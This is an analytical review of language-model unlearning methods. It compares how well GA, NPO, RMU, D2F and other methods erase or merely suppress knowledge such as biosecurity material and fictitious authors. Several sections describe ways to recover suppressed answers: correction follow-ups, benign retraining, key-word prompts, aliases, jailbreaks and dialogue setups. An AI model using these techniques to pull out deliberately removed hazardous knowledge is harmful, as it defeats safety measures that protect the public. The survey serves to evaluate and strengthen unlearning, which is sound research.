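A model that never gives the forgotten answer, however a user asks, may have lost the information. It may also still hold the information and merely not output it, or be too damaged or too rigid to answer much of anything. All of these produce the same low score on the forgotten questions. A recovered answer is therefore evidence that knowledge survived, but a missing one proves little. Other tests can tell the explanations apart:

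| Test | Knowledge erased | Knowledge suppressed | Model damaged or rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | As good as before | As good as before | Often much worse |
| Multiple choice with the first pick barred | Chance | Above chance | Above chance if only the choice of letter is broken |
| Further training on text without the answer | Answer stays lost | Answer may return | General ability may return, unless the damage is too deep |

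These cases can overlap. Many of the models below seem to be damaged and also to hold suppressed knowledge.

### GA and NPO at the bottom of the scale

Unlearning biosecurity should leave a model's knowledge of history or law alone, but in Pan and Wang's experiments, GA and NPO lowered scores on MMLU, a four-option general-knowledge exam, to near the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The original Llama scored 57.36%, compared with 24.81% after GA and 27.70% after NPO. Adding a retain term or a KL penalty barely helped, since the best of the six Llama models reached 29.97%. All six Zephyr models fell from 55.24% to between 23% and 25%. The RMU models kept nearly all of their original scores, with 55.22% for Llama and 54.28% for Zephyr.

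The comparison with RMU is uneven because the RMU models were published versions that still worked. GA and NPO are fairly well matched with each other, but only because both lowered the exam score to about chance.

Like the repeated scores in the conversation experiment, the first-round scores in the cybersecurity correction test suggest that many of these models answer nearly every question with the same letter, though this is an inference. Five of the six GA and NPO versions of Zephyr scored 26.57%, and all three NPO versions of Llama scored 26.93%. If two models guessed independently on about 2,000 questions, their scores would be identical about one time in 70.

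A model that answered every question with the same letter would score poorly on both WMDP and MMLU, even if it knew the answers. Llama-GA scored at chance on both exams, yet it correctly answered about two thirds of the biosecurity questions it had missed when it could not repeat its first choice. Its MMLU score may understate its general knowledge just as badly. Part of what Pan and Wang call recovery may therefore be the repair of a broken answer format, which would help the model on any subject.

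The correction tests, which barred the first choice, covered only WMDP questions. Running them on MMLU questions too could have helped show whether the unlearning was selective. If the MMLU scores had jumped as much as the biosecurity scores, it would hardly have been selective.

Their conversation experiment provides a partial check because it measured scores on both exams. Multiple-choice questions on sociology had raised Llama-NPO's MMLU score more than its biosecurity score. The version that had unlearned cybersecurity shows the same pattern, regaining 44% of the points it had lost on MMLU and 28% of those it had lost on cybersecurity. This suggests that NPO suppressed the chosen topic more strongly, on top of the general damage. But the sociology questions come from MMLU itself, so they may just prepare the model better for that exam.

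### Stronger unlearning makes models stop revising

Pan and Wang also trained GA and NPO models at different learning rates. A higher learning rate makes each update larger and so makes unlearning stronger. As the rate rose, second-round accuracy fell in all three correction tests, but the share of answers that the models changed after being told they were wrong or asked to reconsider also fell towards zero. The lower accuracy therefore may not mean that the information was better hidden. The gain from earlier conversation shrank too, for both the forgotten topic and MMLU.

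They conclude that stronger unlearning appears more robust because it makes the model rigid, not because it erases more. Rigidity explains the results of the two tests in which the model is allowed to repeat its answer. It can't explain the results when the first choice is barred, because even the most rigid model must then pick another letter. If accuracy falls in that test as well, the model's ranking of the remaining options has become less informative. Either unlearning has removed some knowledge, or it has damaged the model's ability to read the question and compare the options. MMLU scores fell along with the WMDP scores, so damage probably accounts for much of any such drop.

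A developer who watched only the leak rate would keep raising the learning rate and end up with a model that answers every question with the same letter. The developer could catch this with little extra work by tracking the rate of changed answers, especially if they also measured it on questions the model should still be able to answer.

### RMU breaks down when the conversation touches the topic

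RMU looks like the exception because it kept the exam score and barely reacted to corrections. The table shows how MMLU accuracy, in percent, changed when Pan and Wang put a short conversation before the exam question. All the unlearned models had been trained to forget biosecurity.

| Model | No conversation | After sociology questions | After biosecurity questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 57.36 | 62.46 | 61.69 |
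| Llama, GA | 24.81 | 25.77 | 24.91 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.70 | 35.77 | 32.39 |
| Llama, RMU | 55.22 | 60.85 | 22.95 |
| Zephyr, original | 55.24 | 56.27 | 55.80 |
| Zephyr, GA | 23.85 | 31.61 | 30.56 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 23.00 | 23.70 | 23.98 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 54.28 | 55.40 | 25.32 |

After five biosecurity questions, Llama-RMU's score on all other subjects fell to 22.95%. The score was the same when the earlier questions had no answer options, when they were about cybersecurity, and when Pan and Wang replaced the conversation with worked examples. A Zephyr model trained with GA to forget cybersecurity also scored 22.95%, without any conversation, so both models were probably answering every question with the same letter.

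This probably happens because the biosecurity questions stay in the model's input, and RMU has trained the model to produce useless activations for such text. The model still uses those activations when it processes a later question about law. A student who asks two questions about viruses and then one about the French Revolution might get a nonsensical answer to the third.

RMU's resistance therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. When its first choice was ruled out, the RMU model scored close to chance on the forgotten topic, as a model without the knowledge would. But a question about that topic may put the model into the scrambled state, in which it couldn't use the knowledge even if it had it. Follow-ups in the same conversation can't distinguish these explanations, because the text that triggers the failure stays in the input.

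### Retraining an unlearned model

Researchers can also train the unlearned model a little more to see whether the information was still in the weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, the Yi-6B model processed 100 requests in a row to remove research abstracts and computer code. GA brought the model to 0%, and retraining restored it.

Attempts to recover the erased information from the same model without retraining it failed. Rewording the inputs gave an accuracy of 0.03%, as did a jailbreak prompt, and compressing the weights to 4 bits gave 0%. But GA had also wrecked the model's performance on retained text, leaving it able to do almost nothing, so these results are weak evidence about whether a working model would have kept the information hidden.

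The next table compares the accuracy of Yi-6B under GA and NPO after 100 requests, before and after retraining on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Method | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | GA | 16.8 | 14.4 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
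| 0.000003 | NPO | 78.3 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 65.5 |
| 0.000005 | GA | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.000005 | NPO | 51.0 | 52.3 | 82.7 | 65.5 |
| 0.00003 | GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.00003 | NPO | 37.8 | 37.9 | 57.0 | 45.6 |

Neither method lowered the forget score much at any setting without also lowering the retain score. At the two lower learning rates, GA disabled the model, but retraining restored everything. Only GA at the highest rate made the forget set hard to recover, and it also permanently destroyed the model. NPO did far less damage at the same rates, as its fading updates would predict, though some of its damage at the highest rate was also permanent. The study found the same contrast between the methods on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

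Retraining on the forget set is a crude test, however, because it teaches the model the text it was supposed to forget. Some retrained models scored above the original. Retraining on other text is more informative. Retraining on retained or unrelated text restored almost nothing when the amount of text was one tenth the size of the forget set. When the amount equaled the whole forget set, retraining on retained text brought forget-set accuracy to 75.9%, and retraining on unrelated text brought it to 65.7%.

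These numbers may partly reflect general language ability, so they don't prove that the forgotten text survived. On abstracts and code, accuracy probably means the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, and many tokens in any abstract are predictable. The original model scored 65.5% on the retain set, so a model that has regained its general ability to write English and code could score 65.7% on the forget set without remembering anything specific. Testing a model trained without the forget set would show how much of the accuracy comes from general ability, but the study has no such reference.

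More selective methods came closer to durable forgetting. In one run, the experimenters combined GradDiff with a technique that updates only the weights most important to the forget set. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. Training on unrelated text then raised forget-set accuracy to only 31.5%. The study calls this seemingly irreversible. The hedge is fair because the experimenters didn't retrain this model on the forget set, and in the main experiments retraining on a tenth of that data had been enough to restore performance.

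### Relearning from text without the answer

The retraining text must not contain the answers, or the model could simply learn them from it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call retraining on text without the answers benign relearning. They had Zephyr unlearn hazardous material, then trained it briefly on general paragraphs, derived from public articles, that contained no direct answers to the test questions. A language model judge rated its free-text replies to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

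| Method | After unlearning | After benign retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| GradDiff | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92, so retraining undid most of the effect of all three methods, with no real difference between the families. But the judge rated the quality of the answers, and in the examples Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model writes broken text. Any training that restored its fluency might raise the score, whether or not dangerous knowledge returned. So here too, it is hard to tell whether unlearning damaged the model or suppressed its knowledge.

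Their test on TOFU avoids this problem because a fluent model can't easily guess an exact book title. They used GA to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget 10 fictitious authors. For each author, they chose one book and retrained the model only on questions that never mention it. When asked to continue a list of one author's famous books, the original model named *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, it wrote "Tensor Law", and after retraining, it wrote *Le Petit Sultan* again. After light unlearning, more than 70% of the chosen titles returned. Fewer returned after longer unlearning, which could mean that GA had erased more or that it had damaged the model more.

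An artificial experiment suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on long strings of common first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then had it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. When they retrained it on strings that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark", the model again became more likely to write "Mark". When the original strings had contained the pair seven times, the pair returned in every test after 17 retraining steps. With three repetitions it returned in 23% of tests, and with one it never did.

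Unlearning had made both names unlikely without breaking the link between them. Methods that lower the probability of every token in an answer can leave such links in place, so anything that brings back the first part of the answer may bring back the rest. In a conversation, the user might supply the first part. Hu and colleagues think a prompt alone could also cause this effect, but they didn't test it.

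In these tests, retraining an RMU model easily restored its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on the topic, but not its ability to complete sentences about it. Retraining worked much better when the researchers knew which layer RMU had altered. The recovered multiple-choice ability suggests that RMU's near-chance scores in the correction test don't prove that the knowledge was erased.

### Why the wording of an answer returns before its topic

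Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence form matters more than subject when further training restores erased knowledge. On an earlier benchmark, the most relevant text produced the strongest recovery, but the sets of text differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. Most of that advantage disappeared when Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score reached during training. For Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

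The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and TOFU's 10-author forget set. Each target question gave an author's birthplace and birth date and asked for their full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. A reply counted as recovery only if it contained the exact full name.

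After 50 steps of unlearning with GA, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, even though many of those questions contained the missing names. Retraining on similarly worded questions about other authors brought the names back within a few updates. Similar wording also worked better with NPO. This recovery is among the strongest evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the questions that worked didn't contain the names and a model is very unlikely to guess them.

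Yoon and colleagues then split each answer into its standard phrasing and the words that carry the fact. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", everything before the name is phrasing that many answers share. They compared the average loss on the two parts:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the training increasingly suppressed the phrasing relative to the name. This is probably because training on every forget answer suppresses the same opening words, while each name occurs in far fewer answers. Once retraining restores the opening, the model can go on to produce the name.

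Single-question scores miss this weakness because a model that can't begin the sentence never reaches the answer. A follow-up query could supply the opening by asking the model to complete "Benedikt Oyarzun's father worked as a". Yoon and colleagues changed the weights, so they didn't show that such a prompt works, but their result makes it worth testing. They also report that refusal training, for instance with DPO, is far easier to undo by changing the weights than unlearning with GA or NPO. This fits the evidence that refusal training can leave the old answer almost intact.

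### How far the internal activations move

Scores can't distinguish a disabled model from a destroyed one, but activations sometimes can. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* measures how far each layer's average activation moves along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. The mean over all layers, which the study calls the PCA distance, is zero if nothing has moved. These are the results for Yi-6B after 100 GA requests:

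| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Distance on the forget set | Distance on the retain set | Distance on the forget set after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 121.5 | 104.6 |

Between the second and third rows, accuracy falls by only nine points, but the distance grows more than tenfold. Only the model with the smaller distance recovered. At every learning rate, GA moved the activations on retained text almost as far as those on forget-set text, so the change was hardly specific to what the model should forget. The distance is useful for predicting whether retraining will work, but a large value here mostly means that the model is ruined, not that the information was cleanly erased.

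### Attention to the words in the question

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, look for the change from the outside. They delete one token $x_i$ from the question $x$ and measure how much less probable the model's answer $y$ becomes:

$$C(x_i,y)=LP(x,y)-LP(x\setminus\{x_i\},y)$$

$LP$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The answer depends on the tokens with a large $C$. Zhang and colleagues call the model's focus correct if these tokens largely match those from before unlearning.

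On news questions, a GradDiff model kept the correct focus in 56% of the cases where it still knew the answer and in 32% of those where it had forgotten it. For NPO with a retain term, the shares were 81% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by drawing the model's focus away from the key words. The comparison doesn't establish this, because each measurement uses the answer the model gave, so the lost focus could just as easily be an effect of forgetting as its cause. For example, when the model changes its answer about a nurses' pay rise from 6.5% to 7%, different words may support the new figure simply because it is a different figure.

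The stronger evidence is that the FocusOnKey prompt could recover forgotten answers without any change to the model's weights. It points the model to the old key words by adding a sentence such as "Focus on [the key words] to answer." The table shows the percentage of forgotten answers it recovered.

| Forgotten material | GradDiff | GA+KL | NPO with retain term | NPO+KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 27.7 | 38.7 | 73.1 | 69.2 |
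| Harry Potter | 42.9 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 28.2 |
| Biosecurity (WMDP) | 60.3 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 39.6 |

NPO leaked much more on news, GA leaked somewhat more on biosecurity, and the Harry Potter results were mixed. The biosecurity figures deserve the least weight because the questions are multiple choice and the experimenters tried several combinations of key words, which gave the models several chances to guess correctly. The news samples also seem small, since GradDiff's percentages are consistent with 47 forgotten questions and those for NPO with a retain term are consistent with 26.

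Finding the key words also requires the model from before unlearning, which an ordinary user doesn't have. But a user who repeats the important words of a question may come close to finding them by accident. The news results at least show that NPO suppressed many answers the model still held. GradDiff's lower recovery on news could reflect better erasure or more damage.

Zhang and colleagues describe a dilemma in which current methods either leave knowledge recoverable or harm the whole model. GA and NPO face this dilemma at most of the settings above. Training at a moderate strength leaves answers that a prompt or some retraining can recover, and training hard enough to prevent this also reduces the model's general ability.

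### What a fair comparison needs

To compare how well GA and NPO hide information, an experimenter should first match the models on what they can still do, by training models with each method at several strengths and choosing pairs with equal scores on retained questions. Those scores should be well above chance, and the retained questions should have the same format as the forgotten ones. The two models in each pair should also have forgotten about the same amount, as measured by single questions. Otherwise, whichever method was applied more strongly will look safer. For multiple-choice tests, the experimenter should report how often each model picks each letter, and for open answers, how often it writes a coherent reply.

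The follow-ups should also go to a retrained reference, so that the experimenter can subtract its gain. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the unlearned model's percentages of right answers before and after the follow-up, and $F_1^*$ and $F_2^*$ are those of the reference, the excess recovery is

$$E=(F_2-F_1)-(F_2^*-F_1^*).$$

In the repetition test by Reisizadeh and colleagues, NPO's leakage on TOFU rose by 54 points as the number of answers increased from 1 to 128. The retrained reference's leakage rose by 45 points, so NPO's excess increase was only 9 points. Such differences are less reliable when either model's leakage is close to 0% or 100%.

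It is hard to give both models the same conversation because each model's first reply becomes part of it. If the user objects only to wrong answers, the models also receive objections on different questions. The experimenter can solve both problems by writing the same wrong first answer to each question into both models' conversations and then sending the follow-up. A second run in which the models give their own first answers would show what real users would see.

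WMDP has no retrained reference, so scores after a follow-up have to be compared with the chance level under that follow-up's rules. The same follow-ups should also be used on questions from subjects the model was meant to retain. If scores on those questions rise as much as scores on the forgotten ones, the follow-up has probably repaired how the model answers and revealed little about what unlearning hid.

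Each method also needs several training runs, since another random seed might reverse the ranking. No published comparison of GA and NPO seems to combine matched models, a retrained reference and real follow-up turns.

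## Which changes to training help forgetting hold up in conversation?

The losses for GA and NPO cover the first question and the old answer, but not the model's first reply or the user's follow-up. Researchers have proposed several training changes that might make forgetting hold up better anyway. Some add questions or answers to the training data, and others act on the model's internal activations.

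| Change to training | With gradient-based losses | With preference-based losses | Closest test to a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ways of asking about each fact | Tested with GradDiff | Tested with NPO | Reworded, reversed and indirect questions |
| The model's own leaked answers | Tested with GradDiff | Tested with NPO | One question asked up to 128 times in separate chats |
| Edited answers that leave out only the fact | Fits only in part | Tested with DPO | Clues spread over several turns |
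| Suppressing a person's activation pattern | Untested | Tested with DPO | Single prompts written as a short dialogue |
| Random noise on retained text | Should fit a retain term | Tested with NPO and DPO | None |

In none of these tests does the user call an answer wrong or ask for a second look.

### More ways of asking

A forget set often has only one wording for each fact. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, trained on many wordings instead. They collected 25 facts about each of four real topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

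For every fact, the researchers wrote a direct question, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and a reverse question, which gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. A language model then produced 15 variants of each. Indirect questions leave out the shuttle's name and refer to "the disaster of January 1986". The model being tested never saw indirect questions in training, so they test whether forgetting carries over to a new kind of question.

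The retain set is equally varied. It includes other facts about the same shuttle, facts about similar accidents, and questions with the same sentence pattern on other topics, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. It also includes questions that use "Challenger" in another sense, such as how deep the Challenger Deep is.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the table compares this wide training set with a narrow one that has only direct questions and retained facts about related topics. Each fact has about 45 test questions and counts as revealed if any one of them brings it out, which makes the test strict. JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse.

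| Method | Facts revealed, narrow set | Facts revealed, wide set | Retained, narrow set | Retained, wide set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Better data helped both families. GradDiff revealed fewer facts and retained almost twice as much knowledge, while NPO revealed far fewer facts but lost one point of retained knowledge. Most of NPO's gain came from reverse questions, where the share of revealed facts fell from 92% to zero. The wide set includes reverse questions, so this result is close to testing the model on what it was trained on.

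The indirect questions are a better test of transfer. After narrow training, they revealed another 12% of the facts beyond those the direct questions had revealed, with both GradDiff and NPO. After wide training, they added nothing with GradDiff and 4% with NPO. That suggests real transfer, although 12% is only three of the 25 facts.

The wide set did not make GradDiff's replies readable. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics one after another from the same Llama model, 84% of GradDiff's answers to forget questions were gibberish, compared with 25% for NPO. GradDiff still revealed 38% of the facts, and NPO revealed 29%. On Ministral-3-3B, GradDiff revealed only 6% and NPO 36%, but 94% of GradDiff's answers were gibberish, so a follow-up question would probably get more gibberish.

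French and Spanish questions, role play and other jailbreaks raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points for any method. This increase understates what such prompts can do, because it excludes facts that any of the ordinary wordings had already revealed.

### Refusing after half an answer

Refusal training doesn't cover replies that begin like the old answer, so a user might get around the refusal by supplying that beginning. JensUn++ addresses the gap by training on mixtures of the old answer $y$ and a refusal $r$:

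$$\tilde y(i)=(y_1,\dots,y_i,\;r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

The number $i$ of tokens from the old answer varies at random. The model learns to give the refusal's first token at every position up to and including the point where the old answer breaks off, and then the rest of the refusal. For Benedikt Oyarzun, one mixture might be "Benedikt Oyarzun's father worked as a I am unable to verify this information." The sentence is ungrammatical, but it trains the model not to write "ferry mechanic" after "worked as a", where ordinary refusal training has no example.

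The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions. It has a fixed maximum, so it can't grow without limit as GA's loss does. The same measure keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to its original ones.

After training with JensUn++ to forget all four topics, Llama revealed 3% of the facts and produced no gibberish. Its retained score fell from 53.2% to 51.6%, and its score on facts closest to the forgotten topics fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. It is hard to tell how much the mixtures contributed, because JensUn, which lacks them, revealed only 12% of the Challenger facts after narrow training, compared with 4% for JensUn++, and the two methods also balance the forget and retain terms differently.

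This technique suits losses that train the model toward a refusal, such as DPO. GA and NPO have no preferred answer to insert after the partial one. Peleg and colleagues didn't test the technique in a dialogue, but they did put three questions about retained facts before each test question, which gave the model some earlier context.

### Training on the model's own leaks

Training a model to forget one sentence may not remove other wordings of the same fact. A fixed forget set might contain the statement that Oyarzun's father "worked as a ferry mechanic", while the unlearned model sometimes writes that he "repaired ferries for a living". Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose leak@k measure counts leaks over repeated samples, propose a method called RULE that looks for such answers and trains the model against them.

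RULE starts with several rounds of ordinary unlearning and then repeats three steps. It samples a varied set of answers to each question from the current model. It scores them against the true answer and adds those above a threshold $\tau$ to the forget set:

$$\tilde S_f=S_f\cup\{(x,\hat y):\text{score}(\hat y,y)\geq\tau\}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the true answer and $\hat y$ the sampled one. The method then trains on the enlarged set and starts again with the updated model. A similar filter adds sampled answers to the retain set.

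The procedure changes the data and leaves the loss alone, so it works with either family. Reisizadeh and colleagues used it with GradDiff on TOFU and with NPO on MUSE's news articles. The results are very different:

| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 16 | Leak in 128 | Material to retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, GradDiff | 26% | 65% | 84% | 36% |
| TOFU, GradDiff with RULE | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 40% |
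| MUSE, NPO | 23% | 77% | 94% | 30% |
| MUSE, NPO with RULE | 15% | 50% | 68% | 20% |

On TOFU, RULE nearly eliminated the leaks and improved the retained score, perhaps because the retain set had also grown. On MUSE, it left most of the leakage after 128 answers and lowered the retained score by a third.

One likely reason is that TOFU tests the same questions that RULE samples during training. MUSE's training data consists of articles, which Reisizadeh and colleagues first had to turn into questions, and the test questions may differ from those. If they do, the MUSE result is a better guide to what happens when a user words a question differently. But the two experiments also differ in model, loss and scoring, and neither family was tried on both benchmarks, so we can't tell from them which family RULE helps more.

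### Removing the fact and keeping the sentence

*Decouple to Forget* introduces D2F, which treats as sensitive only the private facts that an answer adds to what the question already said. GPT-4o splits the answer into short factual statements, and a checker helps find the smallest set of statements whose removal stops the leak. The model then learns to prefer an edited answer without them.

One TOFU question asks about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The original answer is that he is a civil engineer, and the edited one is that he "works in a technical field". The loss is a version of DPO:

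$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+e^{\,s^{-}-s^{+}}\right)$$

Here $s^+$ is the log-probability of the edited answer, given the question and the list of facts without the sensitive ones. The score $s^-$ is the log-probability of the original answer, given the question and the full list. Both scores use masks that give extra weight to the changed words, so training acts mainly on "civil engineer" and much less on "the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a". Two further terms protect retained text.

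D2F needs an edited answer, which limits it to preference-based losses. Gradient ascent could still use the masks to lower the probability of only the words that state the fact.

These are results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's largest forget set. The forget rate is the share of forgotten knowledge missing from the replies.

| Method | Forget rate | Retained knowledge | ROUGE-L on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
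| Original | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GA | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| DPO with the facts blanked out | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| D2F | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The comparison with GA and NPO is uneven because neither trained on any retained text, while D2F had two loss terms for it. Their learning rates were also about 33 and 100 times as high as D2F's. Replacing the sensitive words with "[REDACTED]" is a more useful control because it uses the same markings of those words as D2F. It achieved much of D2F's advantage over DPO in retained knowledge, with a somewhat lower forget rate.

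D2F depends on marking the right words. When the experimenters moved the markings to harmless parts of the answer, the forget rate fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

Its edited answers can also reveal part of the erased information in conversation. For a civil engineer, the answer "a technical field" is true, so it narrows the possibilities and invites the user to ask which field. A reference model retrained without the erased data would more likely name some other profession.

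### Changing what happens inside the model

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, start from the model's activations. They run prompts about one person, such as Taylor Swift, and prompts about other people, and subtract the average activations:

$$\mathbf d=\operatorname{mean}(S_{\text{pos}})-\operatorname{mean}(S_{\text{neg}})$$

The direction $\mathbf d$ is the person's "signature". A temporary module weakens the part of an activation that lies along this direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Its strength depends on $\sigma(k(z-\tau))$, where $z$ measures how unusual the activation's alignment with the signature is. With the chosen values, $k=1.6$ and $\tau=3$, the module is almost off at $z=0$, half on at $z=3$ and 96% on at $z=5$.

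The module only produces training examples. In each direct preference optimization (DPO) pair, the module's suppressed answer is preferred and the original model's factual answer is rejected. Additional loss terms penalize the old answer and the person's name, while others limit changes to unrelated behaviour. Training stores the result in a small set of added weights, and the developer can then remove the module. Gradient ascent (GA) doesn't use preferred answers, so it would need a different way to learn from the module.

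Mahmood and colleagues tested prompts that replace the person's full name with, for example, an alias or a quiz clue. The table shows the share of these prompts that recovered the person on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompt | Original | SimNPO | Activation signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 63.9% | 74.6% | 20.2% |
| Alias only | 88.9% | 87.9% | 22.5% |
| Clue about a related fact | 79.0% | 90.9% | 15.5% |
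| Pressure to answer | 69.7% | 70.9% | 34.1% |
| Answer in another language | 84.5% | 93.8% | 32.8% |
| Written as a dialogue | 41.9% | 51.5% | 23.5% |

The scoring rule sets a low bar for a successful attack. A prompt succeeds if the reply names the person or contains at least 15% of the associated keywords, or if associated tokens have an average probability of at least 2%. The probability criterion can count information as recovered even if a user would never see it.

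The SimNPO model still named the person in 73% of ordinary replies. It had hardly unlearned anything, so its scores are weak evidence about preference-based unlearning. GA and NPO appear only in the paper's TOFU comparison, where their scores are copied from Fan and colleagues.

Scores on most of the eight general tests changed by about half a point or less, but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 78.9% to 74.5%, and a social-reasoning test fell from 59.9% to 56.0%. The method also suppressed some musicians who were not targets. On a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the replies never named the target, but the probability of tokens associated with that person tripled at the start of the reply, so the missing name didn't show that the association had weakened.

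Dang and colleagues add small random noise to the model's activations on retained text during training, to stop forget-set words from disrupting answers to harmless questions. They compare these words to planted triggers. Because the noise is added on the retain side, the method can be combined with NPO, DPO and other objectives, and it should also work with GradDiff's retain term.

Peleg and colleagues tested an RMU model after narrow training by asking which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The model repeated the word "Answer" instead of giving the letter L. It reacted this way to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to the word in lower case.

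Training with noise might prevent the collapse that Pan and Wang saw in RMU models after a few biosecurity questions in a conversation. That would keep the conversation usable, but it would not necessarily keep the erased information hidden. A model that stays coherent after a forget-set word might even reveal it more readily. There seems to be no multi-turn test of noise training.

### What the multi-turn tests measured

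D2F has the most direct multi-turn result. Its forget rate was 0.95 in 80 TOFU dialogues and 0.96 on the original single questions, a difference of less than one question. ROUGE-L on retained answers fell more, from 0.92 to 0.82, but the measure of retained knowledge stayed at 0.92, so the model may have kept the facts and worded its answers differently.

The experimenters ran this test only on D2F, so it can't show that D2F hides the erased facts better than GA or NPO does. They also didn't run it on the retrained reference or on the original model, whose score would show whether the dialogues could draw out the facts at all.

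A separate test used a jailbreak prompt, sent as a single message, on GA, NPO and D2F. GA's forget rate fell from 1.00 to 0.95 and NPO's from 0.95 to 0.86, while D2F's rose from 0.89 to 0.98. But D2F's retained knowledge fell from 0.92 to 0.76. The jailbreak seems to have made the model less able to answer questions of any kind, so the higher forget rate is not clear evidence of better protection.

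Mahmood and colleagues did test other methods with dialogue prompts, but these prompts only imitate a conversation. Each one contains a short invented exchange or a series of reasoning steps that gradually introduces a clue, and the model replies once. Recovery fell from 41.9% to 23.5%, a relative drop of 44%. This was the smallest relative improvement among the nine prompt types, compared with 68% overall. The percentages imply 184 such prompts for the original model and 165 for the competing methods, so the methods may not have been compared on exactly the same prompts.

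Unlearning is tested much more often with reworded questions and retraining than with conversations. Peleg and colleagues, for example, retrained their unlearned models on retained text. When all four topics had been removed together, the model unlearned with JensUn++ revealed the fewest facts after retraining. This result is useful to a developer who plans to update the model, but it doesn't show how the model responds when a user objects to a wrong answer it gave earlier in the conversation.

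RULE, which samples only first answers, could be extended to cover that case. After the model's first reply, the developer would add "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong" and sample a second reply. If the second reply leaked the erased information, the developer would add it to the forget set along with the conversation before it. The forget loss, which could be GA or NPO, would then depend on $p(a\mid q,r_1,f)$, where $r_1$ is the first reply and $f$ is the follow-up.

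The retain set would need the same follow-ups. Otherwise the model might learn to answer any objection with a refusal or nonsense, or to repeat its first answer whatever the user says. None of the methods above trains on such exchanges.
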